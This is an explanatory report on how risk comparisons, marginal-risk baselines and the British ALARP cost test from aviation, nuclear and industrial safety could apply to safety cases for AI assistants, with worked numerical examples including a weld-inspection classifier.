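In 2009, MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared version 7.1 of TCAS II with version 7.0 on 500,000 encounters generated from a statistical model of US air traffic. When both aircraft follow their instructions, the risk ratio is 1.59% for the new version and 1.61% for the old, so either version prevents more than 98% of near-collisions. The Laboratory also varied which aircraft carried the system and how their pilots responded. The new version lowered the risk overall, and substantially in some combinations. The benefit of the upgrade therefore depends heavily on what pilots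 do, which is an assumption in the simulation.

Kochenderfer (2011) tested an early form of the new logic against TCAS on the same millions of encounters. This is good practice because an oddity in the sample then affects both systems. The new logic had a lower probability of collision and gave fewer alerts. The number of alerts matters because a designer could reduce collisions by making a system alert more often, until pilots stopped trusting it. Prototype tests under way when the Flight Safety Foundation reported on ACAS X also focused on both measures.

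An average over all encounters can hide cases in which the new system is worse. ACAS Xa, the newer system, gives about 60% fewer instructions to climb or descend than TCAS II. But TCAS II is slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system. Its advantage there is about a tenth of ACAS Xa's overall advantage, so it would change the ranking only if such encounters were far more common than engineers assume. Collision-avoidance systems can also cause collisions by sending one aircraft into the path of another. The risk ratio includes these collisions only if the simulation includes the circumstances that cause them.

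Londner (2015) examined a worst case in which an unmanned aircraft changes its rate of climb or descent to head towards an airliner's intended path. ACAS Xa was still safer than TCAS and more robust to these manoeuvres. An AI developer can make a similar comparison by having red-teamers attack the old and new versions of a system with equal effort and search for attacks that work only on the new one.

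However, the developer has no equivalent of the encounter model. Aviation engineers build theirs from radar recordings of real traffic, but nobody has a representative collection of attempts to misuse an AI system. Even in aviation, engineers need an estimate of how often encounters happen today before they can decide how low the risk ratio must be.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked Norman Rasmussen of MIT to lead a study of how likely reactor accidents were and what harm they would do. More than 50 people worked on it. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), Rasmussen's study became the first full hazard model of a nuclear power plant, and it used fault trees and event trees to calculate the probability of each accident sequence. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 and said in its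 press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

That was the wrong kind of comparison for an uncertain hazard model. The figures for activities such as flying came from counts of actual accidents, while the nuclear figure came from a calculation. Any error in the calculation affected only one side, so it changed the ratio directly. The comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers avoids this problem because both sides are counts.

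The NRC later asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study dealt badly with common causes of failure. On the other hand, it gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, and it often used the cautious values that regulators prefer. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the electricity industry's own assessment of the study, argues however that the risk figures were at most four times too low and probably too high.

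Lewis and colleagues had more confidence in the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. Safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study attributed much of the risk to small coolant leaks, human error and "transients", which are disturbances such as a pump failure. Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulation to match. To show how useful such a ranking can be, they cited a check valve problem that turned out to be the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor. The industry had dealt with it by 1978, which made those reactors safer even if the calculated probability was wrong.

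In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pumps in its secondary cooling system failed, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators misled by their instruments shut down pumps the reactor needed. The accident combined a transient, a small leak and human error.

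This is good evidence for the ranking, but it comes from only one accident. As Bartel notes, the study had not identified the exact sequence, and it had analysed a reactor of a different design. The three categories are also broad enough to fit many possible accidents.

Lewis and colleagues did not accept the whole ranking either, because they were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. A fire can disable many systems at once, and the study was weak on failures with a common cause, so its estimates for fires could easily have been further off than its estimates for leaks. If so, the errors would not cancel when the two hazards were compared, even though both estimates came from the same hazard model.

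### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an AI system adds to what would exist without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several baselines developers can use, including unaided human performance, the technology of some earlier year, the company's previous system and a competitor's system. The choice of baseline can matter more than anything the developer measures. In the table, the assistant with its filter causes 0.077 expected deaths a year. The table assumes that if the company withheld the assistant, its users would turn to the alternative in the first column and cause some of those deaths anyway.

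| What users would have instead | Share of the deaths that would happen anyway (invented) | Marginal risk in deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Books and search engines | 30% | 0.054 |
| The company's previous assistant | 80% | 0.015 |
| A competitor's assistant with weaker safeguards | 95% | 0.004 |

Developers have good reasons to look at marginal risk, which is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. In a "human uplift" study, for example, researchers give one group an AI system and another only a search engine, then compare how well they do at the same task. If the task is easier than a real attack, it is easier for both groups, so some of the error cancels. Marginal risk also bears directly on the decision to release. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a costly safeguard may prevent very little harm, and a developer who adopts it alone may lose customers to a less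 careful rival.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should state the result as an absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the absolute increase scales with the estimated number of attempts, so if the company has underestimated that number tenfold, every figure in the last column is ten times too low.

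Comparing a company's system with a competitor's introduces another source of error. The company has tested its own system but may know the competitor's only from published results, and it may not be able to see some of the competitor's safeguards. Because the two kinds of evidence are so different, there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel. Williams and colleagues warn that a company could overestimate a competitor's abilities or underestimate its safeguards, then wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. They found that, as of October 2025, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to competitors' systems.

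### How small additions accumulate

Suppose regulators allow any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, and count earlier releases as part of the existing risk. If 24 releases each add the full 10%, the total risk grows to $1.1^{24} \approx 9.8$ times its starting level, although every release complied with the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth when developers use existing systems as the baseline. If regulators instead capped each addition at 10% of the original risk, 24 releases could raise the total to 3.4 times its starting level. The risk would grow more slowly but still without an upper limit.

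Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer weakens its safeguards and the others follow because their marginal risk has fallen. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts marginal risk with static historical standards, which compare against a fixed point in time, so growth remains visible.

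The forum post *marginal risk is bs* illustrates the moral objection with a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another is just as careless, which the post says obviously doesn't excuse it. That is right, but the marginal risk in this example isn't low. With two such laboratories the monthly chance is 1.99%, so each adds almost a full percentage point even though the other is just as careless.

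The excuse works better if the two risks are substitutes. A terrorist who already has one AI system's help may gain nothing from a second. Williams and colleagues point out that this requires the terrorist to know that the first system can help, to be able to switch to it easily, and to be unable to do more with both systems than with one. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use an unsafe system, and the chance of losing control of an AI system may grow with the number of such systems. For these risks, a developer adds about as much risk whether or not its competitors are careless.

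Marginal contributions can also be zero even when the harm is real. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

The usual reply to the objection is that developers should report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also asks them to state whether their baseline includes existing AI systems, because their current policies are inconsistent about this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic aims to be candid about absolute risk in its new risk reports, even where marginal risk is small.

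An absolute risk estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude, so reporting it is not enough. But a developer can recalculate it with the same hazard model at every release, and the trend may be more reliable than the level. The developer can use the marginal risk of a release to judge whether withholding it would make people safer. Governments need the trend in total risk, because they can restrict all developers at once.

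### When a comparison can support a safety case

The NRC's 1979 instructions to its staff are still a sensible starting point. Staff could compare accident sequences if the sequences were similar enough that poor data didn't invalidate the comparison. They could use the study's estimates to compare designs only if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account, and they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on those estimates.

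To compare two options for an AI system, the developer puts both through the same hazard model and tests, then lists everything that differs between them, including how attackers will respond. Errors about these differences don't cancel out, so the developer has to argue for each difference separately. The developer also needs a separate argument about rare catastrophes and about faults that could disable several safeguards together.

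The baseline needs a fixed date, and the developer can infer that the new system is acceptable only if somebody has already shown that the baseline is. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare this principle with marginal risk in AI, but point out that AI developers have no shared baseline. When ACAS Xa replaces TCAS II on an aircraft, it also removes the old system's risk. But a new AI assistant usually joins the assistants already on the market, so it can be as safe as any of them and still raise the total risk.

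Finally, the claim should be modest enough to still hold despite errors the developer can't rule out. The company in the assistant example could claim that its filter at least halves the risk, instead of claiming a tenfold cut. This holds if missing pathways that the filter doesn't affect cause up to about 0.62 deaths a year, or if users respond with up to five times as many attempts, but not if both happen. However, halving the risk brings it below the target of 0.3 only if it started below 0.6, and the company's mean estimate is 0.77.

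## What must be shown before residual risk counts as reduced as far as practicable?

A developer must show that it follows established good practice, that it has looked for every other credible safeguard, and that any safeguard it rejected would cost grossly more than it is worth. British regulators use this test to decide whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Good practice and the search for safeguards still count if the hazard model is badly wrong. Rejecting a safeguard on cost is harder to defend, because the safeguard's value depends on how many deaths it would prevent, which is estimated from the hazard model.

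### A ruling about a coal mine

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A miner had died when the side of an underground road gave way, and the court had to decide whether the Coal Board could reasonably have secured it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, quotes two of the judges in its guidance to inspectors. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

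The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a safeguard, so a start-up faces the same test as a large competitor.

The courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. In *Baker v Quantum*, the court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law, as quoted in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. In November 2025 a taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing the test with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Many of the people it consulted thought the way companies and regulators interpret ALARP should be reconsidered, and its interim report says this interpretation encourages risk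 aversion. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* promises to complete the taskforce's reforms by the end of 2027. However, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some of the promised clarifications of how to define risk were over 90 days late by September 2026.

### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into three regions, using a framework that HSE first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE is revising its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but says it does not intend to change the framework's principles.

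| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Show that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the controls in place and take any further measures that are reasonably practicable |

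HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in construction, a worker's risk of death in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000.

Risk to one person is a poor measure for an AI assistant that could harm anyone in the country. The mean estimate for the assistant example, 0.77 deaths a year, is an annual risk of about 1 in 90 million for each person in a country of 70 million. The assistant would have to cause 70 deaths a year for the average person's annual risk to reach 1 in a million. HSE notes that a risk can be small for each individual but unacceptable across the whole population.

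HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident at a major industrial site intolerable if it would kill 50 or more people and is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, extends the limit by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 5,000 people would then be allowed no more than once in 500,000 years.

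In one variant of the assistant example, such an event happens once in 5,000 years, which is 100 times too often. The same rule would allow an event with five deaths only once in 500 years, but the company's best guess is once in 50, so the assistant would be over the limit even without the large events. Exceeding it doesn't settle whether the assistant's risk is tolerable, because HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations. An AI regulator would have to set its own limit for a service that people use nationwide.

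### What the demonstration contains

The withdrawn guidance for chemical sites reduces the task to two questions the operator must answer about each possible major accident: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

The operator answers the first question by systematically listing further safeguards. Measures that remove the hazard, such as replacing a dangerous substance with a safer one, come first, followed by measures that control it. HSE commissioned databases of safeguards and their costs so that its inspectors could check whether an operator had left anything out.

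*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies this order to an AI system that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. There is too much training data for the developer to remove all the relevant information, so it trains the system to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, it also adds further guardrails. The company in the assistant example would also list identity checks, account monitoring and restrictions on who can use the assistant.

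Next, the operator adopts established good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. HSE looks for good practice in approved codes, government guidance and technical standards. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the operator has to fit one however briefly the machine runs. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says an operator can't use a cost-benefit calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. A tenfold error in the hazard model therefore doesn't change what the operator has to do at this stage. The practice could still be outdated or rest on an old mistake about the risk.

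The second question applies to every measure left on the list. If a measure looks reasonable on engineering grounds, the operator has to adopt it or show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If several options pass this test, HSE wants the one, or the combination, that leaves the lowest residual risk. It won't accept a less protective option just because that option is much cheaper.

Finally, the operator records its reasons for refusing a measure and reviews the decision when relevant new knowledge or technology emerges. A useful record includes what would reverse the decision, such as a lower price or a higher estimate of the risk.

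### The cost test

When a measure needs a numerical comparison, the operator has to adopt it unless

$$C > F \times V \times \Delta D$$

where $C$ is the yearly cost of the safeguard, $F$ is the disproportion factor, $V$ is the value of averting one death, and $\Delta D$ is the expected number of deaths the safeguard averts each year.

The value $V$ comes from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, not from the price of a particular person's life. A value of £2 million means that lowering a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £20 to them. HSE used £1,336,800 in 2003, and *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update* (Goodfellow, 2025) puts the figure at about £2 million after inflation.

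HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor $F$, but considers a factor above 10 unlikely. It says its nuclear inspectors used rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The estimated frequency is once in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing those deaths and injuries would be worth only £9,283 over that time. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. If the true frequency is once in 1,000 years, that limit rises to £9.3 million. Any error in the estimated frequency changes the limit in the same proportion.

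Suppose the new filter in the assistant example costs £5 million a year (an invented figure), and assume a value of £2 million per death averted and a factor of 10. The filter cuts the risk tenfold, so it averts 90% of the expected deaths.

| Estimate used | Deaths a year without the filter | Deaths averted a year | Highest justified cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | 0.09 | £1.8 million |
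| Mean | 0.77 | 0.69 | £13.8 million |
| 95th percentile | 2.8 | 2.5 | £50 million |

The company has to adopt the filter if it uses the mean, but could refuse it if it uses the median. As with the risk target, the mean is the right figure because the formula uses expected deaths. The filter is worth its cost in only about 30% of simulated results, but those results account for more than 90% of the expected deaths. A company that put only its best guesses into the formula would get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic were correct.

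The result also depends on the disproportion factor. Based on the mean, the filter costs about 3.6 times the value of the deaths it averts, so it passes the test with a factor of 10 but fails with a factor of 2 or 3. The risk to each member of the public is low, which suggests a factor of 2. However, HSE says the factor should also reflect the possibility that many people die at once, which suggests a higher one, so the company would have to justify its choice.

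### When the estimate could be badly wrong

HSE expects operators to do a sensitivity analysis, especially if they want to reject a safeguard. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, the cost has to exceed the limit by more than that factor before HSE finds the rejection convincing, unless the operator has already used extreme values.

Under this HSE rule, a developer can't treat its own uncertainty as a reason to do less, so the company can't use its median estimate to refuse the filter. On that estimate, the filter costs 28 times the value of the deaths it averts, or 2.8 times the limit of 10. But even the number of misuse attempts, the input the company knows best, could be wrong by a factor of three. If the company used the 95th percentile of its risk estimate, it could refuse the filter only if the filter cost more than about £50 million a year.

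When the uncertainty is too large for a useful estimate and there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, HSE applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Analysts construct credible scenarios and make assumptions about some of what they can't estimate. For example, they may treat a suspected carcinogen as if it causes cancer. The more uncertain the likelihood, the more HSE focuses on the consequences. For the assistant, the company might assume that a user obtains dangerous help and ask which safeguards would then limit the harm.

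HSE acknowledges the objection that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases overestimate risk, alarm people and cost too much. It therefore asks for evidence that a scenario is credible, such as a similar activity known to be dangerous or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could occur.

Scenarios don't help with hazards nobody has thought of. HSE calls this ignorance rather than uncertainty, and recommends consulting people from many disciplines and getting outside views on the analysis early.

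A safeguard that works even if the hazard model is wrong should get credit for this in the cost test. Suppose identity checks would cost £4 million a year (also invented) and halve all misuse. Once the filter is in place, they would avert only about 0.04 deaths a year according to the original hazard model, which justifies £0.8 million. But suppose there is again a 10% chance that split requests, which the filter misses, cause five deaths a year. The expected number of deaths averted becomes

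$$0.9 \times 0.0385 + 0.1 \times 2.5 \approx 0.285$$

and the justified cost rises to £5.7 million. The company should then adopt the checks, almost entirely because its hazard model might be wrong. The 10% is a judgement, but the checks are worth adopting if the chance is above about 7%.

New facts can change the result in either direction. If the filter's price fell to £1.5 million a year, even the median estimate would justify it. Five years without a harmful event under the original safeguards would lower the company's mean estimate to 0.23 deaths a year, which would justify spending only £4.1 million. The company could then refuse a £5 million filter if it also satisfied HSE's rule on uncertain inputs.

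### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as "technically feasible". For risks that remain, providers must add controls where appropriate and inform the organisations that use the system. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

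Read literally, "technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it does not take cost into account. A £5 million filter and a £50 million filter are both technically feasible. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, so a provider might still argue that an expensive measure is unreasonable. The article sets no disproportion factor or numerical limit for acceptable risk, which leaves more room for dispute than HSE's procedure.

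A developer can establish whether a safeguard is feasible without estimating how many deaths it would avert, but the hazard model's uncertainty still matters when the developer decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act wouldn't normally apply to a general-purpose assistant unless it was used for a high-risk purpose.

### Unsettled practice and the cost of delay

British companies usually show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by following good practice, but AI developers have little established practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues point out that other industries derive safety requirements from regulations and standards that AI doesn't yet have. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves its detailed ALARP guidance for work where good practice is not yet established or where there is a risk of disaster. Both conditions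 may apply to an AI developer, who would then have to justify far more decisions individually.

A developer can't show that it has done enough just by matching its competitors. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. If all developers use the same weak filter, that shows the filter is affordable but not that it is sufficient. For a new installation, HSE starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable and asks whether a better one is also reasonably practicable. An AI developer could start from the best safeguards that any comparable company already uses.

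Safety work can also delay a release, and under HSE's rules for lost production, the cost of the delay depends heavily on whether the developer describes the income as lost or postponed. Suppose the assistant would earn £2 million a week and the company postpones its release by four weeks (both figures are invented). If the company loses that income for good, the delay costs £8 million. If it earns the same amount at the end of the assistant's life two years later, HSE would count only the lost interest, about £0.5 million at 3.5% a year. A developer whose system will soon be obsolete has a reasonable case for the higher figure. But HSE also expects companies to schedule safety work for times when they would not be operating anyway, which for an AI developer could mean doing it alongside other work before release.

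In HSE's view, a railway operator doesn't have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers onto the roads, because it can't control or reliably predict their choices, although the government may consider this. By the same reasoning, the assistant's developer could not refuse the filter on the grounds that it might drive some users to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Arguments from marginal risk would then be for the government to consider and would not belong in the developer's ALARP case.

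### Can ALARP deal with catastrophic harm?

Feakins and colleagues note that if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, would appear infinite. They claim that ALARP eases this problem because whoever is responsible for the risk may decide to deploy the system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

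The cost test has the opposite effect. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it even slightly less likely is worth an infinite amount, so no cost can be grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including never releasing the system.

A finite figure avoids the infinity but makes the result depend on a tiny probability. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a safeguard that lowers its probability by one in a billion averts eight expected deaths. At £2 million per death and a factor of 10, this justifies spending £160 million. If the safeguard lowers the probability by one in a million, it justifies spending £160 billion. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell which amount is right. The £2 million is also doubtful, because it reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, which is very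 different from what a society would pay to survive.

The developer can still follow the rest of the ALARP procedure by listing safeguards, adopting good practice and comparing options by how much they lower the probability of the same catastrophe, which doesn't require putting a value on the catastrophe. This helps the developer decide what to do first, but it doesn't establish when the developer has done enough.

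Under HSE's framework, a cost-benefit analysis can't justify a risk above the upper limit of what is tolerable. HSE says society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. It will also consider banning an activity if nobody can find a control they are confident would work. Britain has banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967 because exposure to it is so hard to control.

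People applying ALARP mostly assume that the activity will go ahead. HSE says it could not reject a design outright if the business could not exist without it, and would instead ask how to reduce the design's risks. Whether to release an AI system that might cause a catastrophe is therefore a separate decision. Feakins and colleagues leave that decision to the risk owner, which for an AI system would usually be the developer, although most of the people who would suffer have no part in it. Leaving it to the risk owner is reasonable when society has already judged the risk tolerable, but ALARP can't be used to make that judgement.

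### Cases written to confirm a conclusion

The developer also estimates the costs in its own ALARP case and has an interest in making them look high. HSE counts only what is necessary to implement a measure, subtracts any savings and challenges costs that look excessive, but an outsider would find it hard to check an AI developer's claim about how many customers a filter would drive away. In the assistant example, a modest exaggeration would let the company refuse the filter. Doubling the filter's estimated cost and halving the estimated deaths averted would raise the cost from 3.6 to about 14 times the benefit.

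Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found a similar problem in the safety case for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they failed to deal with the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that set out to argue an aircraft is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. An ALARP case can fail in the same way if the people preparing it start by assuming that no further risk reduction is reasonable.

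Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written with the people who operate the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the proposal. A new name might remind authors to look for danger, but it doesn't change their incentives.

Feakins and colleagues propose building the safety case throughout development instead of writing it just before release. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce similarly says that safety cases should be written for the operator's own use rather than as paper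 exercises for regulatory approval.

Starting the safety case early also closes a loophole in ALARP. HSE accepts that adding a safeguard to an existing plant can cost more than including it in a new one, so an old plant may be ALARP at a higher level of risk. Similarly, an AI developer that ignored dangerous training data until the system was finished could refuse to remove it because retraining would be too expensive. If the safety case begins before training, the developer has to consider removing the data while it is still cheap to do so. But people who write a safety case early can be just as biased towards their employer's plans as those who write one late.

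Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for systems with machine learning, address this bias more directly. They ask safety case writers to look for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a claim) and suggest that someone could develop a counter-case to refute the claim. For an ALARP claim, people with no stake in the release could write a counter-case for each safeguard the developer rejected, using their own estimates of its costs and benefits. If the company had rejected the filter based on its median estimate, the people writing the counter-case would only have to replace the median with the mean.

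## What does the full argument look like for one AI system?

A complete argument identifies the decision that the AI system would change, estimates the system's error rates and the consequences of its errors, compares it with the alternatives, and assesses whether more testing or another safeguard would be worthwhile. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for a program that classifies X-ray images of welds. Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. In their calculation, human inspectors are the better choice on projects with many defective welds, and a mixture of classifier and inspector is better where most welds are sound. The calculation doesn't establish that the remaining risk is ALARP, and it assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes.

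### Three ways to inspect a weld

Welds hold together pipelines, pressure vessels and offshore platforms, and a flaw in one can grow until the structure fails. Inspectors check radiographs of welds for flaws. The example covers cracks, porosity (gas bubbles trapped in the metal) and lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach the full depth of the joint). An inspector gets tired and may need minutes for each image, while a classifier works almost instantly.

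Earlier research had already shown that a neural network can sort these images. Di Francesco and colleagues ask whether a company should rely on one. A classifier creates risk only when somebody acts on its output, so they specify what the company does under each of three methods:

- **Manual:** an inspector reads every radiograph, never makes a mistake, and the company repairs whatever the inspector finds.
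- **Automated:** the company repairs whatever the classifier reports. If the repair crew finds a different defect, the company pays for both repairs.
- **Hybrid:** if the classifier reports a crack or lack of penetration, the perfect inspector checks the radiograph before any repair. The company acts on the other labels directly.

They admit that a perfect inspector is unrealistic, but chose one because it is the hardest benchmark for the classifier to beat.

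| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Manual reading of one radiograph | £350 |
| Repairing a crack | £1,000 |
| Repairing porosity | £500 |
| Repairing lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Leaving lack of penetration unrepaired | The full failure cost |
| Leaving a crack unrepaired | Half the failure cost |
| Leaving porosity unrepaired | A tenth of the failure cost |

The failure cost is uncertain. About three quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost £50,000 on average. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and average £240,000. The overall mean is

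$$0.75 \times 50{,}000 + 0.25 \times 240{,}000 = 97{,}500$$

pounds.

### Error rates from 246 images

The test set contained 246 radiographs. The table, known as a confusion matrix, shows how the classifier labelled them.

| True state | Images | Labelled crack | Labelled lack of penetration | Labelled porosity | Labelled no anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 64 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
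| Porosity | 45 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 7 |
| No anomaly | 77 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 72 |

The classifier labelled 231 images correctly, or 94%. That figure weights all errors equally, but repairing a sound weld costs at most a few thousand pounds, while leaving a defect in place can cost far more. The dangerous errors were the nine defective welds it labelled as sound, two with cracks and seven with porosity.

Di Francesco and colleagues don't use the raw percentages as error rates, because a count of zero in 60 images doesn't prove that an error never happens. They use Bayes' theorem with a Dirichlet prior, a standard way to describe uncertainty about several probabilities that add up to 100%. They set its parameter to 1 for each of the four labels, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image to every cell in the four label columns. The average estimate for each cell is then

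$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{count} + 1}{\text{images with that true state} + 4}$$

This gives miss rates of 4.4% (3/68) for cracks, 16% (8/49) for porosity, and 1.6% (1/64) for lack of penetration. The method also gives a range around each estimate, which narrows as testers add images.

These ranges account only for sampling variation within one research collection. Palma-Ramírez and colleagues built a similar classifier that was right on 98.75% of images from the same collection but on only 75.83% of a private set of poor-quality images, according to *weldinet an improved design of a rigdelet neural network*. A company whose radiographs resemble the private set could have far more errors than the estimates suggest.

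### Expected costs

For a weld whose true state is $s$, the expected cost of an inspection method is

$$R(s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s) \times C(o, s)$$

where $o$ is the classifier's label and $C(o,s)$ is the cost of what the company then does. For a cracked weld under the automated method, a miss has a probability of 3/68 and costs £48,750, which contributes £2,151. Repairing correctly labelled cracks contributes £926, and paying for two repairs after a wrong label contributes £81. The total is £3,158. Di Francesco and colleagues get £3,156, because they average over random samples.

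| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of defective weld, and the hybrid is cheapest for sound ones. The porosity row contains an error, since the published counts and costs give about £2,153 for automated inspection and £2,032 for the hybrid. The other rows match the published counts and costs, and the error doesn't change which method is cheapest.

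A company has to choose one inspection method for the whole project before it knows which welds are defective, so it must base the choice on how many defective welds it expects. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid has the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound, or 83.8% with the porosity row corrected. Below that, manual inspection is cheapest. Full automation is not the cheapest at any percentage. A company can't estimate its own percentage of sound welds from the test set, where only 31% of images show sound welds because the researchers needed enough examples of each defect.

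In the hybrid, an inspector sees only the radiographs in which the classifier has reported a serious defect. The inspector can cancel a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary repair, but never sees a crack that the classifier missed. Even with a perfect inspector, the hybrid leaves the same defects in place as full automation does.

### What is more testing worth?

Value-of-information analysis compares the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of deciding after a test. If $C_m$ is the cost of inspection method $m$ and $z$ is the test result, then

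$$\text{VoI} = \min_m E[C_m] - E_z\Big[\min_m E[C_m \mid z]\Big]$$

The first term is the cost of the best method given present knowledge. Analysts get the second by considering each possible test result, choosing the best method for it, and averaging the costs. If the company would choose the same method whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), which covers ways of inspecting structures without damaging them, applies the same principle to inspection systems, which are valuable only if they change what someone does.

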